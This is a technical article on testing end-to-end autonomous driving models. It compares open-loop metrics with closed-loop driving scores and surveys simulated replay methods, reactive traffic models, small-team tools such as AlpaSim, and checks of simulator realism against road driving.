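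Such a test catches accidental changes that nobody would think to look for, but a difference can as easily be an improvement as a fault. The test is therefore no use for judging a newly trained network, whose output differs on almost every frame. It is useful for checking the code around the network. If that code gives the same output as before, the team knows that any difference between incumbent and candidate comes from the models. It also works when the network should not have changed, for instance after an engineer converts it to run on a different chip, as long as the comparison tolerates small rounding differences.

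Average error reveals faults that affect most frames. If an engineer gets the camera's mounting angle wrong by one degree, every path misses by about 1.7 metres at a distance of 100 metres, and the average rises at once. Swapped cameras, corrupted weights and failed training runs are just as easy to find.

To check a single behaviour, the team writes an assertion, a condition that a program can mark true or false. For a segment in which the human stops at a red light, the assertion might be that no planned path extends past the stop line while the light is red. *Replay Testing*, an open-source tool for the robot framework ROS, replays recorded data through the robot's software and runs the developer's assertions on the result. A segment has 1,200 frames, which take about a second to process at the speed assumed above. An assertion catches a specific fault that an average would hide, but only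 if somebody has thought to check for it.

### How a model with a low error can drive badly

comma.ai's first design was a network that predicted the human's steering angle from an image. The company's founder, geohot (2023), in *Imitation Learning*, recalls that it drove for perhaps ten seconds before its errors accumulated and the car drifted to one side of the lane. Predicting a whole path instead of an angle did not solve the problem. Harald Schäfer, the company's head of autonomy, writes in *Autonomy* that a model that has only learned the likeliest human path will drift out of the lane. For years openpilot relied on detected lane lines to keep the car in place and used the predicted path only where the lines were unclear. A model that could steer well without them arrived as an option in March 2021 and became the default in July 2022, after the company had begun training its models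 in a simulator.

The drift comes from errors too small to matter on any one frame. If a model on a straight motorway steers slightly left, along a curve with a radius of 100 kilometres, its path at 30 metres per second is 7 centimetres off after four seconds. In an open-loop test, the error stays at 7 centimetres for the whole segment. If the model steers the car and never corrects itself, the offset grows with the square of the time, and the wheels cross the line after about 14 seconds.

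A good driver would correct the offset long before that, but human drivers who are 20 centimetres off centre often carry on straight, so a network that imitates them may learn to do the same. The recordings also contain few examples of a car well off its proper line, so the test hardly measures the skill the model lacks. Average error also doesn't show whether a model's plans are steady, because a model whose paths are alternately 20 centimetres too far left and too far right has the same average error as one that is always 20 centimetres too far left. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) points out that such jumps from frame to frame can destabilise the controller that turns the path into steering.

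The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that comparing a model's path with a single human path also penalises good alternatives. The comparison can even favour a terrible path over a good one. Suppose a mattress lies in the road, and half of all drivers pass it 1.5 metres to the left and half 1.5 metres to the right. A model that always passes on the left, as half the drivers do, is 3 metres from the human path the other half of the time, so its squared error averages 4.5. A model that drives straight over the mattress is always 1.5 metres away, so it gets a lower squared error of 2.25.

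Models can also score well by continuing what the car was already doing. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which a simple network given only the car's speed and acceleration matched the best open-loop scores on nuScenes, a standard driving dataset. A team should run a similar image-free baseline on its own suite, since only the improvement over that baseline can come from the images.

Assertions have the same weakness. Suppose the human driver approaches the red light at 15 metres per second and starts braking 56 metres before the line, at a steady 2 m/s². From then on, a model that merely continues the recorded deceleration plans to stop exactly at the line, and passes. Before that point, a model that would not stop for the light plans to cover 60 metres in the next four seconds, so it fails only when the car is less than 60 metres from the line. The assertion can therefore distinguish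 these models from one that stops for the light only between 60 and 56 metres, which is a quarter of a second, or five frames out of 1,200.

Those five frames barely affect the average error. On the suite of 16,800 segments, the worse of the two example models should fail nine times. If its plans are wrong by three metres for two seconds in each failure, the nine failures add about a twentieth of a millimetre to the average error. Retraining the same network from a different random start would probably change the average by more than that.

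### The 2018 study

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) was among the first papers to measure how well open-loop scores predict how a model drives. The researchers trained 45 networks in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, on between 0.2 and 80 hours of data, using various architectures and training methods. The networks chose only the steering angle, while an expert program controlled the throttle and brakes. Each evaluation combined scores on recorded driving with 25 closed-loop trips to a destination. Before calculating correlations, the researchers dropped the half with the worst open-loop scores.

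With ordinary recordings from a forward camera, the mean squared steering error had a correlation of only 0.39 with the share of trips completed (leaving out the sign, as for all correlations with errors in these two studies). The mean absolute error, which gives large mistakes less weight, reached 0.61. Two cruder metrics did slightly better:

- Quantized classification error sorts steering into left, straight and right, and counts the frames on which model and human disagree. Its correlation was 0.65.
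- Thresholded relative error counts the frames on which the model's error exceeds a fixed fraction of the human's steering angle. Its correlation was 0.64.

They also tried adding up errors over successive frames, so that a steady bias would count for more than random wobble. This did not improve the correlation, though it should have if compounding were the full explanation.

Changing the recordings helped more than changing the formula. When Codevilla and colleagues added two side cameras pointing 30 degrees left and right, the correlation for plain squared error reached 0.77. The side cameras show roughly what the car would face after turning off course, so the score now measured some of the recovery skill that ordinary recordings leave out. With recordings in which they had disturbed the expert's steering, the correlation was 0.54. A team with only forward cameras could get part of this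 benefit by shifting the recorded images sideways, a simple form of simulation.

Two of the networks had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The steering prediction of the network that crashed had a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average error.

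In the test closest to the team's problem, Codevilla and colleagues compared networks in 12 small groups and checked whether the one with the best open-loop score was also the best driver. Each group had two to four networks that differed in one respect. Choosing by squared error, the standard metric, identified the best driver in six groups, and choosing by thresholded relative error did so in ten. Random choice would have been right in about four, so squared error was not much better than guessing. Luck in the driving results may explain some of the misses, because several networks completed only one or two of their 25 trips in the unfamiliar town.

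### The 2025 study and its uncertainty-weighted error

The 2018 experiments used simple towns and steering alone. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar repeated them with stronger models and harder driving. They started from TransFuser, a network that combines camera images with laser scans and plans a series of waypoints, and varied its inputs and its image-processing network. They saved a copy every 10 rounds of training up to 40, and made further variants by switching off 10 to 30% of the network at random during testing, which gave them 82 models.

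Each model drove Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 kilometres. The main closed-loop result was the Driving Score, which is the share of each route completed multiplied by a penalty for collisions and other infractions, averaged over the routes. The two metrics that had done best in 2018 did worse here, and quantized classification error did much worse.

Aich and colleagues proposed giving more weight to frames on which the model is unsure. They run the model several times on the same frame, each time with a different random part of the network switched off, a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The variance of the outputs, uᵢ for frame i, measures the uncertainty. The uncertainty-weighted error is then

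UWE = Σₜ βₜ × mean over frames of (uᵢ^γ × Lₜᵢ)

Here Lₜᵢ is an ordinary error on frame i, such as absolute or squared error. The parameter γ sets how strongly uncertainty counts, and the weights βₜ combine the different kinds of error. With γ = 1, a frame with ten times the variance counts ten times as much. Long stretches of empty road therefore contribute little, and the metric doesn't require labels for other vehicles.

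| Open-loop metric | Correlation with Driving Score | Chance of ranking two random models correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Quantized classification error | 0.22 | 57% |
| Thresholded relative error | 0.56 | 69% |
| Best of the earlier metrics | 0.61 | 71% |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, with dropout | 0.69 | 74% |
| Uncertainty-weighted error, with several networks | 0.80 | 80% |

The last column converts each correlation r into the probability of picking the better of two models, 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that the two scores follow a joint normal distribution. Even the best version would pick the worse model one time in five. That version estimates uncertainty from an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, so it needs several times as much computation.

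These odds are for two models drawn at random from the 82, which include half-trained networks and networks with up to 30% switched off. A team choosing between two good models will see a much narrower range of scores. If those models' open-loop scores vary only a quarter as much as those of the 82, and the relationship is otherwise the same, the correlation falls from 0.69 to about 0.23 and the chance of picking the better model falls to 57%. The published correlation may also be somewhat too high if Aich and colleagues tuned γ and the weights βₜ on the same 82 models.

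Letting each model set its own weights causes a more serious problem. Suppose the candidate doesn't detect a stationary lorry and plans to drive on, with the same output on every pass. Its variance is close to zero, so its worst mistake gets almost no weight. The team can avoid this by taking the weights from one fixed model and applying them to both models being compared. Fixed weights seem to work just as well. Aich and colleagues tried them as a robustness check and found correlations of 0.67 and 0.73, depending on how long they had trained the model that supplied the weights.

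Aich and colleagues also tested small physical vehicles. In short indoor tests with traffic lights and moving toys as obstacles, an uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with every driving measure. On longer routes that a radio-controlled car drove across a pedestrian plaza, the weighted error best predicted success, but the unweighted error better predicted the Driving Score. They leave tests of full-sized cars in city traffic to future work.

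### Newer scores and evidence from Waymo

Wang and colleagues compared published results instead of training models. They measured closed-loop performance by the Driving Score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes, each built around one edge case according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026). For seven methods, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and Driving Score. The numbers in their table give −0.14, but neither value is distinguishable from zero with so few methods.

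A newer open-loop score called NAVSIM did far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over eight methods. It put 25 of the 28 possible pairs of methods in the right order. NAVSIM checks whether the planned four-second path would hit anything, leave the road or make too little progress, while the other road users follow their recorded paths. Any safe path that makes progress can score well, so the score doesn't penalize good alternatives.

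In one of the three mistakes, the best method on NAVSIM came second in closed loop. The other two involved SafeDrive, a cautious planner with the best collision score, which fell from third to fifth. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to penalties for driving too slowly. Driving slightly too slowly has little effect over four seconds, but over a whole route the car can miss a green light, fall behind and run out of time. They add that the same model's Driving Score can vary by about five points between runs, and that eight methods is a small sample. Even the best of the eight completed only 70% of the routes without an infraction, so the comparison provides little evidence about models that fail once in thousands of hours. Aich and colleagues tested NAVSIM's score on their 82 models and found it less accurate than their own metric.

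The best evidence for open-loop scores comes from Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained one family of planners at many sizes on 447,000 hours of human driving. As they used more computation for training, the prediction error fell in a regular way and closed-loop results improved too. A team that only makes its model larger, or trains it on more data of the same kind, can reasonably take a lower error as a good sign. Wang and colleagues caution that the relationship does not hold between different architectures. It can also fail when the training method changes, as it did in Goff and colleagues' experiment at comma.ai.

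### Deciding with an open-loop score

An open-loop score is good enough to reject a broken model. If the candidate's error is twice the incumbent's, the team can skip the simulator run and look for the bug. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reached a similar conclusion for one component of a driving system. Across 16 object detectors, all the standard offline scores correlated strongly with how well the car drove, and the paper describes them as reliable for rough comparisons and quick tests of an idea.

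The limit on how much a model's path error can rise before it is rejected has to be loose. In the comma.ai experiment, the two networks that drove well had path errors 2% and 9% higher than the one that drove badly, so a rule against any increase would have rejected both good models and kept the bad one. A sensible limit might be 20 or 30%, checked against past models whose driving the team already knows. When a model fails an assertion, someone should watch the video before rejecting it, because the model may have planned something different but safe.

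Below that limit, a lower error does not justify releasing the candidate. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for improving trained driving models, treats open-loop scores as auxiliary indicators because they cannot measure how a model's errors accumulate or whether it recovers from them.

After scoring, the team can also use the saved plans to compare the two models' paths with each other instead of with the human's, and list the segments on which they differ most. The team doesn't need to judge which path is right, and can even make this comparison in customers' cars if the candidate runs alongside the incumbent without controlling the car. A segment where one model plans to brake and the other to continue is a good place to start a test in which each model's own steering determines where the car goes.

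## Replaying recorded segments in a simulator the model can steer

Simulated replay starts the car at a moment in a recording and lets the model drive from there, so the team can see whether the model corrects its own errors. Once the car leaves the recorded path, the recording doesn't show what its cameras would see or how other drivers would respond. The simulator has to generate both, and either can be inaccurate.

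### One step of the loop

Suppose another car cuts in at second 30 of a segment and the team starts the replay at second 25. The program gives the simulated car its recorded position, direction and speed. It also passes the model the last few real images before the start, which for comma.ai's model means the past two seconds. The program then repeats these steps, here ten times a second:

1. The model receives the latest image and outputs an action, such as a curvature of 0.001 per metre (a bend with a radius of one kilometre) and no acceleration.
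2. A vehicle model, which is a set of equations for how the car responds, turns the action into motion. It holds the steering command back by a short delay and can add disturbances such as wind.
3. The program calculates the car's new pose, meaning its position and direction. At 20 metres per second, the car has moved two metres forward and turned by about a tenth of a degree.
4. The other road users move on by a tenth of a second.
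5. An image generator produces what the cameras would see from the new pose.
6. A checker looks for a failure, such as a collision or a wheel over the line. If it finds none, the loop starts again.

If the model repeats the same steering command for a full second on a straight road, the car ends up 20 centimetres to one side.

The vehicle model should include the delay between a steering command and the car's response. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that responds 0.3 seconds late covers nine metres before it begins to turn. If the driving model corrects abruptly, the car will still be turning after it is back on its line, and may weave from side to side. Without the delay, the same driving model would look steady. Goff and colleagues therefore include delayed steering, wind and other effects in their vehicle model. *openpilot 0.11* adds errors in the gas and brake response, the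 slope of the road, and a mismatch between the real delay and the delay the software expects. comma.ai varies these at random in training so that the driving model learns to cope with them. In a comparison, both driving models should get the same values.

*Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, a paper by NVIDIA and the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, says detailed vehicle physics is rarely the main constraint when testing driving algorithms. Li Auto requires only that the simulated car stay within 0.2 metres sideways and 0.5 metres lengthwise of where it should be. That is reasonable when the model plans a path and a separate controller follows it, but comma.ai's model outputs the curvature itself, so it has to account for the delay.

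The team also has to choose when the driving model takes over. *X-World 1.6* (2026), which describes a simulator built on a world model, starts from a stretch of recording before the event, so that the driving model has time to perceive it, decide and respond. Li Auto has the car follow the recorded path up to a chosen point, then gives the model control. If the handover is too late, a crash may already be unavoidable. An early handover gives the car time to leave the recorded path, so it may be somewhere else by second 30 and never meet the cut-in. For an intervention, it is natural to start when the human took over and run the replay for the five seconds that the team's failure rule allows.

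The simulator should check for collisions and off-road driving using positions and outlines, not the generated images. AlpaSim, an open-source simulator from NVIDIA, does this. According to *OpenLongTail* (2026), a ground surface and a map provide the geometry for these checks, and a separate component draws the images. A blurred image can therefore cause the driving model to make a mistake, but it doesn't affect the checks.

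Checkers still have bugs. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a public competition's page, reports that the evaluator had wrongly failed some runs for leaving a permitted corridor. The organisers fixed the error in October 2026, re-evaluated all the official results and reissued the leaderboards. In an earlier version, some scenes produced violations even when the car followed the recorded human path. A team can catch such bugs by running the recorded human path through the checker before testing any model, and investigating every segment that fails.

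### Reprojecting the recorded frame

The simplest way to make a new image is to move the pixels of a recorded one. The program needs the recorded frame, the camera's pose and a depth map, which estimates the distance to whatever each pixel shows. It uses these to compute where each visible point lies in space, and then where that point would appear from the car's new pose. Goff and colleagues call this reprojective simulation.

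If the camera moves sideways by d metres, a point Z metres ahead shifts by f × d / Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and a move of one metre, a car 10 metres away shifts by 100 pixels and a road sign 50 metres away by 20. If the depth map wrongly puts the car at 12 metres, the program shifts it by only 83 pixels. Such errors vary across the car's surface, so its outline bends or tears. The program also has to estimate what lies behind parked cars, which the camera didn't record. Reflections and headlight beams don't move as they should, which affects night scenes most.

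These artefacts grow with distance, and Goff and colleagues typically keep the simulated car within four metres of its recorded position. That is about one lane width, enough to see a model leave its lane. It is very little distance along the road, because a model that brakes 2 m/s² harder than the human falls four metres behind in two seconds. The program could switch to an earlier frame taken from about the right place, but moving traffic would then appear where it was when that frame was recorded.

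Reprojection needs no lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) and no training for each scene, and it probably takes the least computing of the methods here. comma.ai has also shipped models trained with it. According to a blog post by Goff and colleagues, openpilot 0.8.15 used such a model for steering, and openpilot 0.9.0 used one for both steering and speed.

### Reconstructing the scene

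Neural reconstruction builds a three-dimensional copy of the scene from the whole recording. The usual technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many small, soft-edged coloured blobs. A program adjusts their positions, shapes and colours until pictures of the blobs match the recorded images. The program can then draw the scene from new positions.

This takes more data than reprojection. Li Auto uses seven cameras, lidar and a record of the car's motion. The software also needs labelled boxes around moving objects, because it builds vehicles and pedestrians in layers separate from the road and the background. These layers let a tester move or delete a single car later.

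NVIDIA and Li Auto show results for views three metres to the left of the recorded path. At that distance, the road surface looks visibly worse unless the software also uses the fact that roads are nearly flat. Replays can go much farther. *FlashDrive* (2026), which presents a way to run large driving models faster, reports a maximum distance from the recorded path of 20 metres for the original model and 22.4 metres for the faster version, over 100 AlpaSim clips. Some of those runs may have taken a different turn at a junction. A team should log this distance for every replay and distrust failures far from the recorded path, because the model may have responded to a badly drawn scene.

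Typical artefacts are double images, where the recorded poses were slightly wrong, and blobs floating in the air. Vehicles that the cameras saw from only one side come out blurred or incomplete. Traffic lights can freeze in one colour or blur between two unless the software explicitly models their changes. NVIDIA offers a second network that cleans up the images, but notes that this network usually lowers measured image quality until the team adapts it to its own cameras.

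Most of the computing time goes into reconstructing the scenes, before the first replay. On one graphics processor, NVIDIA reconstructs 3.33 scenes an hour from six cameras and then draws 100 full-HD images a second. If a one-minute segment takes no longer than NVIDIA's benchmark clip, reconstructing the 300 emergency-vehicle segments in the example suite would take 90 hours. All 16,800 segments would take 210 days on one processor, or 26 days on eight. A small team would therefore start with the rare situations, and it can reuse the reconstructed scenes for every later model.

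### Generating images with a world model

A world model is a network trained on a large amount of driving video to predict the next camera images from the previous ones and the car's motion. It doesn't need a copy of the scene. comma.ai's version in *openpilot 0.11* has two billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 million minutes of video, about 42,000 hours. For each replay, it takes two seconds of recorded images, one second of recorded images from later in the drive, and the car's new pose at each step. It can generate up to seven seconds of images between the two recorded clips.

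The simulator generates 12.2 frames per second on each graphics processor. Since the simulation runs at five frames per second, this is about 2.4 times real-time speed. A seven-second replay of 35 frames takes about three seconds. Replaying all 16,800 segments once would take 13 hours per model on one processor, not counting the driving model's own computation. The images are small, at 128 by 256 pixels for each of two cameras.

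A world model has no fixed limit on how far the simulated car can stray from the recorded route. It can simulate a right turn at a junction where the recorded car went straight on, though it has to generate the unrecorded view round the corner. Its typical fault is that errors accumulate, because each generated frame becomes input for the next. Goff and colleagues found it essential to train their model on deliberately corrupted past frames, so that it could cope with errors in the frames it generated.

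The later images in comma.ai's design help with training but cause problems in a test. They show where the human driver ended up, and the world model uses them to find a path back there after a deviation. They also affect the scene. In one published example, a traffic light turns green to match the recorded future. If the driving model stops at a light that the human drove through, the simulator has to reconcile a stationary car with images from beyond the junction. In a test, the driving model is supposed to recover on its own, so a team should be able to use a world model without the later images.

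NVIDIA's world model, OmniDreams, runs alongside a conventional simulator, AlpaSim. AlpaSim tracks the car and the traffic, and OmniDreams generates the camera images from that state, the previous frames and a text prompt. The checker can still use exact positions, and the prompt can turn a clear day into a snowy one. NVIDIA ran the system on 16 of its GB300 processors, which is more hardware than most small teams can obtain. It reports 105 frames per second for each of four cameras, or about 26 images per second per processor. The company also reports runs of several minutes without obvious visual collapse.

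World models can also hide failures in testing, because their training videos show people driving well. If a driving model steers towards the ditch, a world model trained without examples of cars leaving the road may show the car staying on it, and the team may record a pass.

*ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by adding bad driving from the CARLA simulator to the training data. One program drove well through CARLA's towns, while another picked its steering and speed at random. The training set held 4 million clips of online driving video, 85,000 clips of real driving with exactly labelled motion, and 88,000 clips from CARLA. Only about 2% of the clips came from CARLA, and some of those showed good driving.

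To measure the effect of the CARLA clips, Yang and colleagues asked the world model to follow the human driver's path on 540 clips from a Waymo dataset it had not seen, and scored how far the generated motion strayed from that path. The score was 0.86 with the CARLA clips in training and 1.18 without them. An earlier world model, Vista, scored 1.89, and the real video scored 0.58. Even in ordinary driving, adding the CARLA clips removed about half of the gap between the model's score and the real video's.

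No real video exists to compare with simulated bad driving, so Yang and colleagues asked people to judge the results. ReSim got the most votes both for realism and for following the requested path. This is good evidence that the method helps with gross errors such as driving off the road, but votes can't establish whether a car that should miss an obstacle by 20 centimetres does so in the simulation.

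Most driving models convert an image into a compact set of internal features and plan from those. *FlowSim* (2026) predicts the next features directly from the previous ones and a symbolic description of the scene, without generating images. In one example, a car ahead that had stopped at a red light is made to keep driving, and the tested model's outputs change plausibly over 5.5 seconds. However, FlowSim learns from one model's features, so comparing an incumbent and a candidate that process images differently would require a separate simulator for each.

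### How other road users respond

The easiest way to handle other road users is to play them back exactly as recorded. This works as long as the simulated car stays close to where the real one was at each moment. Once it moves away, the other road users still react to what the real car did. Goff and colleagues call this the counterfactual problem.

Replay can produce a false failure. Suppose the human in the recording passes a pedestrian at the kerb at a steady 15 metres per second, with another car following 22.5 metres behind. The candidate slows to 12 metres per second over a second and a half, as a careful driver might, and holds that speed. The recorded car behind stays at 15 metres per second and hits the candidate about eight seconds after it began to brake. A real driver would have slowed down too. An incumbent that ignores the pedestrian avoids the collision, so the test favours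 the less careful model.

Fixed playback can also produce a false pass. Suppose the human driver in a recording wants to change lanes, and a car in the next lane is 15 metres behind and travelling five metres per second faster. The human signals, and the other driver brakes at 2 m/s², matching speed after two and a half seconds with almost nine metres still between them. The human then changes lanes. A candidate that controls its own indicators changes lanes at the same moment, but without signalling or checking the gap. It passes the test because the other car still brakes in playback. On the road, a driver who saw no signal would probably have kept going, and would be 2.5 metres behind and half a second from impact when the candidate moved over.

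Rear collisions need careful interpretation when other vehicles replay the recording, because a vehicle behind won't brake if the model drives more slowly than the recorded car did. NVIDIA ran a driving model built from OmniDreams on 574 AlpaSim scenes of 20 seconds each. Its collision rate was 4.2%, against 6.9% for Alpamayo 1.5, another NVIDIA driving model. Rear collisions accounted for 2.3 of the 2.7 percentage points of improvement, falling from 5.3% to 3.0%. *Lao Siji* (2026), which describes an adaptation of openpilot, notes that other vehicles replay the recording on the AlpaSim competition track it uses. If they also did so in NVIDIA's evaluation, much of the improvement might only mean that the new model stays closer to the recorded speed.

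Deleting rear collisions from the results would be too generous, because a model that brakes hard for no reason causes real ones. A better remedy is to rerun those segments with a following car that can brake. The standard rule for this is the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's acceleration to

a × (1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²), where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the closing speed. The desired gap s\* combines a minimum gap s₀, a time gap T and an allowance for closing speed, while a and b are comfortable rates of acceleration and braking. For the pedestrian example, we can set a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m and v₀ = 20 m/s. If the candidate has slowed to 12 m/s and the following car is 20 m behind, still doing 15 m/s, the following car brakes at about 2 m/s², which removes the false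 failure.

Under this rule, a simulated driver always pays attention and will usually avoid a collision when the model brakes without reason, so the team still needs a separate check for harsh braking. The basic rule also covers only how a driver follows the car ahead, not whether a driver in the next lane makes room.

Learned road users, which are neural networks trained on recorded traffic or by driving among copies of themselves, can cover more kinds of behaviour. In *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues offer an open-source set trained the second way, entirely on CARLA's maps. Their simulator runs 10.5 million agent steps per second on one machine with eight graphics processors, so traffic needn't slow a replay down. But networks trained among their own copies may not drive like people, and if one makes a mistake, the checker may count a failure against the model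 under test.

Li Auto uses playback for its standard benchmarks because playback is the easiest to reproduce. It uses reactive traffic mainly for complicated interactions, such as cut-ins and near misses, where the recording is not enough. It seems sensible for a small team, too, to run everything with playback first, then use reactive traffic to repeat every failure and every run in which the car ended up well ahead of or behind its recorded position. The video is worth watching wherever the result changes.

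### comma.ai's simulator tests

Before comparing driving models, a team should test the simulator, and comma.ai has published a good way to do it. Goff and colleagues took 1,500 segments that the world model had not trained on. In each, they moved the simulated car smoothly half a metre to the left or right over the first 25 frames (five seconds), then let the world model bring it back. A separate network estimated from the generated images how far the car had moved. On average, the estimated movement was in the right direction but smaller than commanded.

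Even on real images, the measuring network misplaces lane lines by about 16 centimetres on average. Random errors largely cancel over 1,500 runs, but a consistent bias would not, so the exact size of the shortfall is uncertain.

In a lane-keeping test, if the images show only 40 centimetres of a 50-centimetre drift, the driving model steers back too gently. A checker that reads the car's position from the images would also miss some line crossings, which is another reason to use the pose from the vehicle model. *openpilot 0.11* repeats the exercise with one-metre deviations and with speeding up and slowing down. It reports that classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the commanded motion on the image, made the world model follow commands much better.

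comma.ai's empty-highway check, called the speed convergence test, measures the driving model instead. With no other traffic in the scene, nobody has to decide how other drivers react. The test does require a simulator with a long reach. Getting from a standstill to 30 metres per second at 1.5 m/s² takes 20 seconds and 300 metres, which is hopeless with a four-metre limit. *openpilot 0.11* blames this limit for the earlier models' unreliable speeds, because comma.ai could not show them in training how to speed up or slow down to a sensible speed. It describes the new model as much more confident, but gives no pass rate.

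Goff and colleagues used MetaDrive, a conventional simulator with computer graphics, to compare networks trained with and without simulation. None of the three networks had trained in MetaDrive, so none could have learned its quirks. In the 24 lane-position scenarios, on straights and in turns, the car started slightly out of place. It had to reach a position where a human driver would settle, which didn't have to be the exact centre. In the 20 lane-change scenarios, the networks received the same trigger signal as in training.

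The imitation network passed only 5 of 24 scenarios, too few for luck to explain the gap between it and the other networks, which had perfect scores. The two simulator-trained networks differed by a single lane change, which could easily be chance. Even a perfect 24 out of 24 only rules out, with 95% confidence, a failure chance above about 12% per scenario. The suite can therefore detect a model that can't hold its lane, but it would not distinguish between the two example models, because both hold their lane for hundreds of hours.

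### Tools for a small team

AlpaSim is probably the most complete tool that a small team can install today. According to NVIDIA, it runs the driving model, image generation, traffic, controller and physics as separate programs, on one graphics processor or many. A single command runs a scene with a ready-made driving model, and a team can plug in its own model through a standard interface. AlpaSim can also change the camera settings and add artificial delays. It comes with about 900 reconstructed scenes, each 20 seconds long.

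Those scenes total five hours of driving. In five hours on ordinary roads, the worse of the two example models would fail 0.005 times on average. The supplied scenes are therefore useful for learning the tool and finding gross faults, but to compare good models, the team has to reconstruct rare situations from its own recordings. This is harder without lidar, which comma.ai's segments don't include.

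Computing time depends heavily on the driving model. *FlashDrive* cut the average AlpaSim step from 1,150 to 463 milliseconds. At ten steps per simulated second, a 20-second scene takes about a minute and a half instead of nearly four minutes, and running all 900 scenes one after another takes 23 hours instead of 58. Smaller models should take much less time.

*Lao Siji* also ran openpilot's shipped model in AlpaSim, with its weights unchanged. Openpilot has no input for a route, so the project sent the benchmark's navigation command through the input that normally requests a turn. It also trained adapted versions. Collecting the data and training took about 36 processor-hours in total, excluding evaluation, so a team with a single machine could do it.

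Rendering extra images in advance is an option between open-loop scoring and full replay, and it takes less computation than full replay. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) explains how the second version of the NAVSIM benchmark does this for positions, directions and speeds that differ from the recording. The benchmark gives most weight to the images that best match where the model would probably have ended up. Every new model can use the same images without further rendering. The method tests whether a model recovers from a given deviation, but it doesn't follow a series of decisions as full replay does.

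KE:SAI, a research group that develops open driving models, helps to organise the AlpaSim competition. Registration closed in October 2026, but the organisers provide smaller sets of scenes and reference results that anyone can use locally. The competition requires a model to fit into 16 GiB of memory and aim to produce a new plan every tenth of a second. These limits are worth copying because they exclude models that drive well only with more time or memory than a car can offer.

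In November 2026 the group released a complete training recipe and a driving model with 68 million parameters, both described in KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026). The model uses only a front camera and the car's speed, with optional points along the route. Training used about 1,800 hours of public data and took less than a day on one machine with eight processors. The release also includes a single command that scores a model on six driving benchmarks. For a small team this may be more useful than the model, because setting up six benchmarks separately could take weeks. The group has also published notes on more than 50 experiments, including failed ones.

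### Whether the benchmarks rank models alike

KE:SAI reports that its model, with the same weights throughout, performs on par with the best comparable published model on each of the six benchmarks. This result doesn't show that the benchmarks would rank several models in the same order, because the best published model differs between benchmarks and each benchmark has its own score. To find out, someone would have to run the same models on all six and compare the rankings.

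Benchmarks can rank the same models differently even when every simulator is perfect, because they contain different mixtures of driving. KE:SAI warns of this effect in its article on the competition. Exposure rates can change the order of two models for the same reason.

The competition's main score tries to reduce the problem with item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its common form, the chance that a model passes a scene is

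1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the scene's difficulty and a measures how sharply the scene separates able from less able models. A program estimates all three from the results of many models. Scenes that everybody passes then have almost no influence on the ranking. But a single ability score still can't describe a model that is better on motorways and worse in cities. Nor is it a failure rate, so for its own decision the team should keep weighting each situation by its exposure rate.

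The published evidence for agreement is limited but fairly encouraging. NAVSIM and Bench2Drive largely agreed in Wang and colleagues' comparison. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compared two image generators inside AlpaSim on 501 scenes, keeping the traffic, physics and starting positions the same so that only the images could change the result. Four driving models ranked in the same order with reconstructed scenes as with the world model.

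That test was easy, however, because three of the four models differed only in their number of cameras (four, two or one), and fewer cameras predictably make a model worse. It provides little evidence about two models as close in quality as an incumbent and its candidate. If possible, a team should run both models on the same segments with two different image generators. If the order changes, the difference between the models is smaller than the error of at least one simulator, and the team needs road data to find out which order is correct.

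## Checking that the simulator agrees with the road

A few hundred hours of driving on the road are enough to test a simulator, though too few to rank two good models by counting failures. The team has one of its models drive a scene on the road, rebuilds the scene in the simulator, runs the same model there, and checks whether it behaves the same way.

The reality gap is the difference between a simulated drive and the same drive on the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of it in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*. They found that a simulator that is easier than the road hides failures and gives false confidence. Faults in the simulator can also cause false alarms, which lead engineers to fix problems that don't exist on the road. Of the studies, 94% report some validation or measurement, but only 61 combine measures from more than one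 of four families: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that using real material in a simulator doesn't prove it agrees with the road, because a model can still make a different decision in a scene reconstructed from real video.

### The ranking matters more than the score

A simulator used for testing doesn't have to look real. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of world models for testing robots, examines instead whether simulated scores preserve the real ranking, success rates and risks of the models being tested. The ranking matters most to a team choosing between two models.

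Suppose the incumbent passes parked cars at 70 centimetres on the road and the candidate at 90. One simulator gives 40 and 60 centimetres. Both figures are 30 centimetres too low, so a rule that fails any pass closer than 50 centimetres would wrongly fail the incumbent, but the candidate still comes out 20 centimetres better. A second simulator gives 70 and 65, which is exactly right for the incumbent but puts the models in the wrong order. A small error that affects only one model can therefore do more harm to a comparison than a large error that affects both equally.

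Much of the published evidence on whether simulators rank models correctly comes from robot arms. In *DREAM* (2026), tests in a reconstructed scene underestimated success rates but ranked three types of robot policy correctly on both tasks. *DreamFAR* (2026) reports that a learned simulator generally overestimated performance but matched the real ranking on two of three tasks.

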